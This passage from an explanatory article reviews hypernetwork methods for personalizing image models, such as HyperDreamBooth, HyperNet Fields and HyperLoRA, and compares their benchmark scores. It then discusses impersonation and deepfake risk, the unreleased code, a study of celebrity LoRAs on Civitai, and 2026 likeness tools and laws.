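1. Pick a photo and a step t between 0 and 500, and have the hypernetwork predict the weights θ̂_t = H(x, t).
2. Put these weights into the image model and calculate one ordinary DreamBooth update from there.
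3. Adjust the hypernetwork so that its prediction for step t + 1 matches the updated weights.

In symbols, with η as the learning rate and L as the DreamBooth loss, training pushes H towards

H(x, t + 1) = θ̂_t − η∇L(θ̂_t, x)

This alone wouldn't set the run's starting point, so Hedlin and colleagues build the starting weights θ_0 into the prediction formula: H(x, t) = θ_0 + (t/500) · H′(x, t), where H′ is the network's raw output. At t = 0 the second term vanishes and the prediction is exactly θ_0. If every later step follows correctly from the one before, the prediction for step 500 gives the final weights of a full DreamBooth run without carrying out the run.

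Hedlin and colleagues' training took 12 GPU-days, less than a quarter of the 50 they estimated for producing HyperDreamBooth's saved weights alone. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because they trained on A100 data-centre cards but made the estimate for a slower consumer card. Their method also made it practical to move beyond human faces. They trained a version on 14,600 animal faces, and it scored higher than DreamBooth on DINO (0.664 to 0.560), CLIP-I and CLIP-T.

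In 903 evaluations of human faces, viewers preferred HyperNet Fields 43.5% of the time, DreamBooth 35.1% and Textual Inversion 21.4%. The study didn't include HyperDreamBooth, so it can't show which hypernetwork preserves likeness better. HyperNet Fields still benefits from about 20 seconds of fine-tuning per person. Without fine-tuning, its Face Rec. score falls from 0.325 to 0.157.

Shrestha and colleagues removed both costs with a simpler design. They insert the predicted weights into the frozen image model, measure how well it reconstructs the photo, and pass the error back through the image model to the hypernetwork. With their penalty on large weights, training needs neither saved weights nor simulated DreamBooth runs. Their table for CelebA-HQ includes a DreamBooth run of their own and the results that Hedlin and colleagues reported:

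| Method | Fine-tuning per person | Face Rec. | DINO | CLIP-I | CLIP-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamBooth | 180 s | 0.356 | 0.539 | 0.609 | 0.275 |
| HyperNet Fields, fine-tuned | 20 s | 0.325 | 0.605 | 0.639 | 0.268 |
| HyperNet Fields, prediction only | none | 0.157 | 0.532 | 0.582 | 0.284 |
| Shrestha and colleagues | none | 0.250 | 0.639 | 0.653 | 0.269 |
| The same without the penalty | none | 0.265 | 0.723 | 0.706 | 0.226 |

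Among the methods with no fine-tuning, Shrestha and colleagues' does much better than HyperNet Fields on face recognition, but it remains well behind DreamBooth. Some fine-tuning on the person's photo therefore still seems to help with faces. Shrestha and colleagues emphasize that their method has the best DINO and CLIP-I scores among those that still follow prompts well. Those scores are not reliable on their own, though, because the version without the penalty has the highest of all and largely fails to follow the prompt.

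Shrestha and colleagues also trained a hypernetwork for objects and animals in general, starting from an existing personalization model, IP-Adapter Plus. The hypernetwork scored 0.739 on DINO on the DreamBooth test set, compared with 0.693 for IP-Adapter Plus alone. So hypernetworks can work beyond a single category, although much of this one's ability came from IP-Adapter Plus.

### Scores from different papers

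Both later papers list HyperDreamBooth's Face Rec. score of 0.655 beside their own scores of 0.325 and 0.250, but these scores may not be comparable. DreamBooth scored 0.618 when Ruiz and colleagues tested it and 0.356 when Shrestha and colleagues did, with the same image model and a test set meant to be the same. The two groups must have run DreamBooth or calculated the score differently.

A face turned into a toy figure naturally looks less like the photo, which is how Hedlin and colleagues explain their low score. But HyperDreamBooth was tested on the same prompts, so they can't explain the gap, though a difference in scale might. Similarity scores of this kind normally run from −1 to 1, with unrelated faces near 0. If Ruiz and colleagues converted them to a scale from 0 to 1, unrelated faces would score about 0.5, which would also explain why all their results are so close together. Whatever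 the cause, only comparisons within one paper are safe, and neither later group ran HyperDreamBooth itself.

### Successors in 2026

Research on predicting LoRA weights has since spread to other tasks and newer image models. In *Compressing Image Style Training into a Single Model Forward*, Duan and Chen (2026) predict a LoRA for an artistic style from one or more example images. They trained versions for Z-Image, FLUX.2 and HiDream-O1. Like Shrestha and colleagues, they pass the image model's error back to the hypernetwork, but they use a different method to prevent copying. The target image has the same style as the examples but different content, so copying the examples' content doesn't reduce the error.

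The hypernetworks that need no saved weights still took about seven days per version to train on eight A100 cards, or 56 GPU-days. That is more than the estimated compute for producing HyperDreamBooth's saved weights, so skipping this step doesn't by itself mean that a hypernetwork takes little compute to train.

In HyperDreamBooth's saved weights, different matrices can give the same weight change. *Prompt2Effect* (2026), which applies weight prediction to video models, addresses the same ambiguity. Its hypernetwork predicts the matrices in a standard form based on singular value decomposition, which gives it a more consistent target. Later work has also kept HyperDreamBooth's two-step approach. The developers of *Qwen-Image-i2L*, a related set of models for the image generator Qwen-Image, suggest starting ordinary LoRA training from predicted weights to reduce the number of training steps.

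Much of HyperDreamBooth's competition now comes from feed-forward models, which take the reference photo as an extra input and don't change any weights for a new person. A service that uses one doesn't have to train or store a weight file for each user. *CopyCat* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these models with methods that need optimization for every subject, including HyperDreamBooth. It finds that feed-forward models often keep a subject's general appearance but lose the fine details, much like HyperDreamBooth's hypernetwork before fine-tuning.

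Their remedy is also a short fine-tuning run, but a single run serves every later user. They train a small LoRA for four steps, about 3 seconds, on one image used as both input and target. On a benchmark of human likeness scored out of 100, this raised the feed-forward model UNO from 59.2 to 69.3 and another, UMO, from 75.2 to 80.3.

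## The unreleased code and the risk of impersonation

Google described HyperDreamBooth in detail but didn't publish the code or the trained hypernetwork needed to run it. Ruiz and colleagues' two versions of the paper, supplement and project page don't mention a release or give a reason for withholding one, so it's unknown whether the risk of misuse was a factor. Many research groups publish papers without code, sometimes for ordinary reasons such as company policy or a lack of time.

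Google did explain a similar decision in 2022, when it withheld the code and a public demo of its image model Imagen, citing the risk of misuse. The HyperDreamBooth paper refers to the Imagen paper when discussing effects on society but doesn't repeat this argument. The two cases also differ because Imagen was a complete image generator, while HyperDreamBooth adds to one that anyone could already download.

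### The societal-impact statement

The statement's two main concerns are that the method might change sensitive characteristics of the person in the photo, such as skin colour, age or gender, and that it might reproduce unfair bias from the image model's training data. According to the *Supplementary Material for HyperDreamBooth*, earlier personalization methods already raised these concerns, and "the only augmented risk" is that the new method is faster and more efficient. The statement doesn't mention impersonation or any other use of a person's face without permission. In 2023 the statement had its own section in the main paper, but in the CVPR version it appears only in the supplement.

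Omitting impersonation is a serious flaw in the list of harms, because the method puts recognizable people into scenes that never happened. The listed harms mostly occur when the picture gets the person wrong. Impersonation does more harm when the likeness is better, so the scores that Ruiz and colleagues present as their main success also measure how useful the method would be to an impersonator.

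The remark about speed is accurate, but how much speed matters depends on who uses the method. One GPU can personalize 288 models a day at DreamBooth's five minutes per person, and 4,320 at HyperDreamBooth's 20 seconds. The increase would help someone who wanted to fake pictures of a whole school or run a website that fakes pictures for paying customers. Someone with a grudge against one person would save less than five minutes, which is unlikely to affect whether they go ahead.

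The switch to a single photo may matter more, because DreamBooth did badly with only one picture, which gave some protection to people with few photos online. A method that works from one profile picture removes most of that protection. But HyperDreamBooth wasn't the only such method. The 2023 preprint by Ruiz and colleagues lists several other fast methods from the same months, including Face0, which needs no fine-tuning for a new face. The claim that other work raised the same concerns therefore holds up reasonably well, but it doesn't justify leaving out the most obvious concern.

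All the faces in Ruiz and colleagues' example pictures are synthetic, "for privacy reasons", and come from a collection called SFHQ. This kept fake pictures of real people out of the paper, which is worthwhile, but the research itself still used photos of real celebrities for training and for the main test. The researchers generated 300 pictures of each person in the test, and they don't discuss whether these people had agreed to it.

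### Versions from outside Google

Outside programmers had already rebuilt DreamBooth for Stable Diffusion in 2022. A developer called XavierXiao made one version with only small changes to the published code for Textual Inversion. It has 7,758 stars (user bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to SourcePulse's *Dreambooth-Stable-Diffusion*.

A developer called JiauZhang made the first attempt to reimplement HyperDreamBooth, creating a public repository at 02:47 UTC on 14 July 2023, within hours of the paper's submission, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Implementation of HyperDreamBooth*. The last change came five days later, when the description still said "WIP" (work in progress). The repository shows early interest in the method, but it is not evidence that anyone had reproduced the paper's results. MFaceTech's later version is more complete and covers each stage of the method.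 It lists no releases, but it includes scripts that users can run to train their own hypernetwork.

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, went further. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *HyperLoRA*, describe a hypernetwork that produces LoRA weights for a face from one photo and needs no fine-tuning afterwards. HyperLoRA also relies on compression. For each LoRA matrix M, the network predicts 128 coefficients α_k and uses them to mix 128 stored matrices:

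M = α₁M₁ + α₂M₂ + … + α₁₂₈M₁₂₈

At rank 8, this reduces the number of values to predict from 11.6 million to 0.14 million. Lightweight DreamBooth also has fixed matrices, but fills them at random, whereas HyperLoRA learns its stored matrices from faces during training. A second set of weights captures clothing and background so they don't become part of the person's identity. The developers trained this set first, on photos with blurred faces.

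On an older data-centre card, HyperLoRA takes about 1.1 seconds to process a photo and 4.3 seconds to generate a picture. In their conference slides, Li and colleagues credit HyperDreamBooth with advancing this line of work but say that its predictions aren't good enough without fine-tuning. They didn't test the two side by side, so it's unclear how much better HyperLoRA's likenesses are.

ByteDance released the code and trained networks for HyperLoRA. Ecosyste.ms' *HyperLoRA* entry lists two versions, one better at preserving likeness and the other better at following prompts. The licence for the trained networks rules out commercial use, and the developers disclaim liability for misuse. Neither the licence nor the disclaimer can physically stop someone from using a stranger's photo, because the software runs on the user's own computer.

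### Did withholding the network make a difference?

Withholding the code and trained network plausibly reduced the risk of impersonation. DreamBooth was easy to rebuild from the paper because it needed only the code, a public image model and some photos. HyperDreamBooth also needs a trained hypernetwork, and Hedlin and colleagues estimate that preparing the training data alone takes 50 GPU-days. Most people who might misuse the method have neither the skill nor the patience for this, but they could have skipped the work if Google had published the network. Developers outside Google who built their own versions shared code but apparently no trained network, which is consistent with this argument.

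However, 50 GPU-days is only 1,200 GPU-hours. At a dollar an hour, preparing the data would cost $1,200, plus the cost of training the hypernetwork. A company or a well-organized group of hobbyists could pay that, and if any one of them published the result, everyone would have it. ByteDance used considerably more GPU time to train HyperLoRA on 4.4 million portraits, running 16 A100 cards for about ten days, or 160 GPU-days.

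Other one-photo tools had also appeared long before HyperLoRA. Li and colleagues compared HyperLoRA with three feed-forward models, IP-Adapter (2023), InstantID (2024) and PuLID (2024). InstantID scored 0.681 for face similarity and HyperLoRA scored 0.678, so people could get about the same measured resemblance without a hypernetwork. InstantID came out in January 2024, six months after the HyperDreamBooth preprint.

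The second argument seems stronger. Withholding the network probably delayed easy one-photo personalization by months at most, and people who could collect more photos already had DreamBooth and LoRA. The delay may still have spared some people from impersonation, but no one can count them. A release under Google's name might also have attracted many more users than the research tools that came out instead, in which case withholding the network prevented more harm than the short delay suggests.

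### Personalized models of real people

The best evidence on misuse comes from *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), which studied downloadable models that people had adapted to draw particular individuals. The study first collected every model tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a large site for sharing image models, from the site's launch in November 2022 to December 2024. These 34,439 models had been downloaded 14.9 million times, or about 430 times each on average. Four in five were also tagged "LoRA".

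The subjects are overwhelmingly women. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted a woman, one depicted a man, and two depicted groups. Many models also seem to have a sexual purpose. About 5,000 were tagged "sexy", but only 77 were tagged "nude" and 46 "nsfw". Hawkins and colleagues suspect that uploaders avoid explicit labels because the site prohibits sexual images of real people.

Not all of the subjects are famous. More than 1,000 models had tags linking the person to Instagram, and one of these people had fewer than 10,000 followers. One-photo methods matter most for people like this, since actors already have thousands of pictures online.

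A fairly small group made most of these models. Half of the site's 2,804 uploaders had shared only one model each, while one person had shared 975. Money doesn't seem to have been the main motive, at least on the site itself, where tips for all the models totaled about $1,500.

In the second part of the study, Hawkins and colleagues labelled by hand 15,349 models from Civitai and Hugging Face, another large sharing site. The models were versions of Stable Diffusion and of Flux, a newer image model released in August 2024. About 7% of the Stable Diffusion models and 29% of the Flux models targeted an identifiable person, and 96% of those people appeared to be women. The researchers found no sign of the subject's consent in any of the descriptions they examined.

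The difference between 7% and 29% may partly reflect how the researchers selected models, which was by searching for "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in the name. That search would miss a model named only after an actress, and uploaders may have been more likely to include the image model's name when that model was new. The total from the first part doesn't have this problem, though it relies on uploaders to tag their own models.

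Neither part of the study measures harm directly. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, and could not see what people did with the models they downloaded. One person may have made thousands of abusive pictures with a model while another never opened the file. The study also covers only public sites, so it misses what people make and share in private. The study does show that once personalizing a model took few resources, thousands of people did it to copy women's faces without any sign of permission.

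Hawkins and colleagues think efficient fine-tuning is the main reason for the growth. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Flux came out, and reached almost 2,400 in December. Flux also produced better pictures, so the timing doesn't show whether efficiency or quality drove the growth. If they are right, HyperDreamBooth's extra speed poses more risk than its societal-impact statement implies. But the largest change probably came earlier, when personalization became possible on a home computer. By the end of 2024, people were advertising LoRA training with about 20 photos in as little as 15 minutes, and cutting that to 20 seconds removes a smaller obstacle.

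None of this harm can be traced to HyperDreamBooth. The study doesn't mention it and names LoRA as the usual technique. The training descriptions quoted in the study involve 20 to 200 photos per person, which suggests ordinary fine-tuning. Nobody appears to have documented a case of impersonation with Google's method or an outside version of it. Such a case would be hard to recognize because a picture rarely shows which tool made it, but there is little reason to expect many, since Google hasn't released its network.

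One-photo methods also weaken one of the remedies that Hawkins and colleagues propose, which is for sharing sites to remove models of people who haven't consented and ask uploaders for evidence of consent. This can work while a model of a particular person takes enough effort to make that it is worth sharing. With a tool like HyperLoRA, a user can make the weights from a photo in about a second and never needs to upload them. A site could then remove only the general tool, which also has many legitimate uses.

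### Likeness tools and the law in 2026

Google now lets the public put a real face into generated video. Rogers (2026), in WIRED's *Google Makes It Easy to Deepfake Yourself*, describes a demonstration of the "avatar" feature in Flow, Google's tool for making AI images and video. Elias Roman, a vice president at Google Labs, had scanned his likeness and could insert himself into any generated clip. Roman said the feature, which uses a video model called Omni Flash, was for creators who want to appear in their content without filming themselves.

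In July, Google added personal avatars to Vids, its video editor for work. Google's *Cast yourself in AI video clips using your personal avatar* (2026) says that users go through a "secure verification process" to capture their likeness. They manage the avatar in their Google account, and an organization's administrators can turn the feature off.

HyperDreamBooth has no consent check, since it accepts any photo of a face. Such a check works reliably only if it can distinguish the account holder from a recording of someone else, but even an imperfect one makes casual impersonation harder. Google can require a check for a model that runs on its own computers, but the developers of a downloadable tool can't enforce one because users can remove it.

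Hosted tools aren't necessarily safe either. A company that hosts its model can restrict what users do with other people's faces, but it has to choose to. NBC News reported on a letter saying that Apple had threatened to remove Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, from its App Store over sexualized deepfakes. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which maps the technologies behind such images, cites the report.

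In the United States, the main federal law on such images is the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. The act criminalizes knowingly publishing intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since 19 May 2026, online platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The act doesn't ban making an intimate image and keeping it private, and it doesn't cover fakes that aren't intimate, such as a picture of someone at a protest they never attended. In Europe, as Hawkins and colleagues describe, the EU's AI Act requires providers of image generators to mark their output as synthetic, for example with a watermark, and Britain's Online Safety Act prohibits sharing sexual deepfakes.
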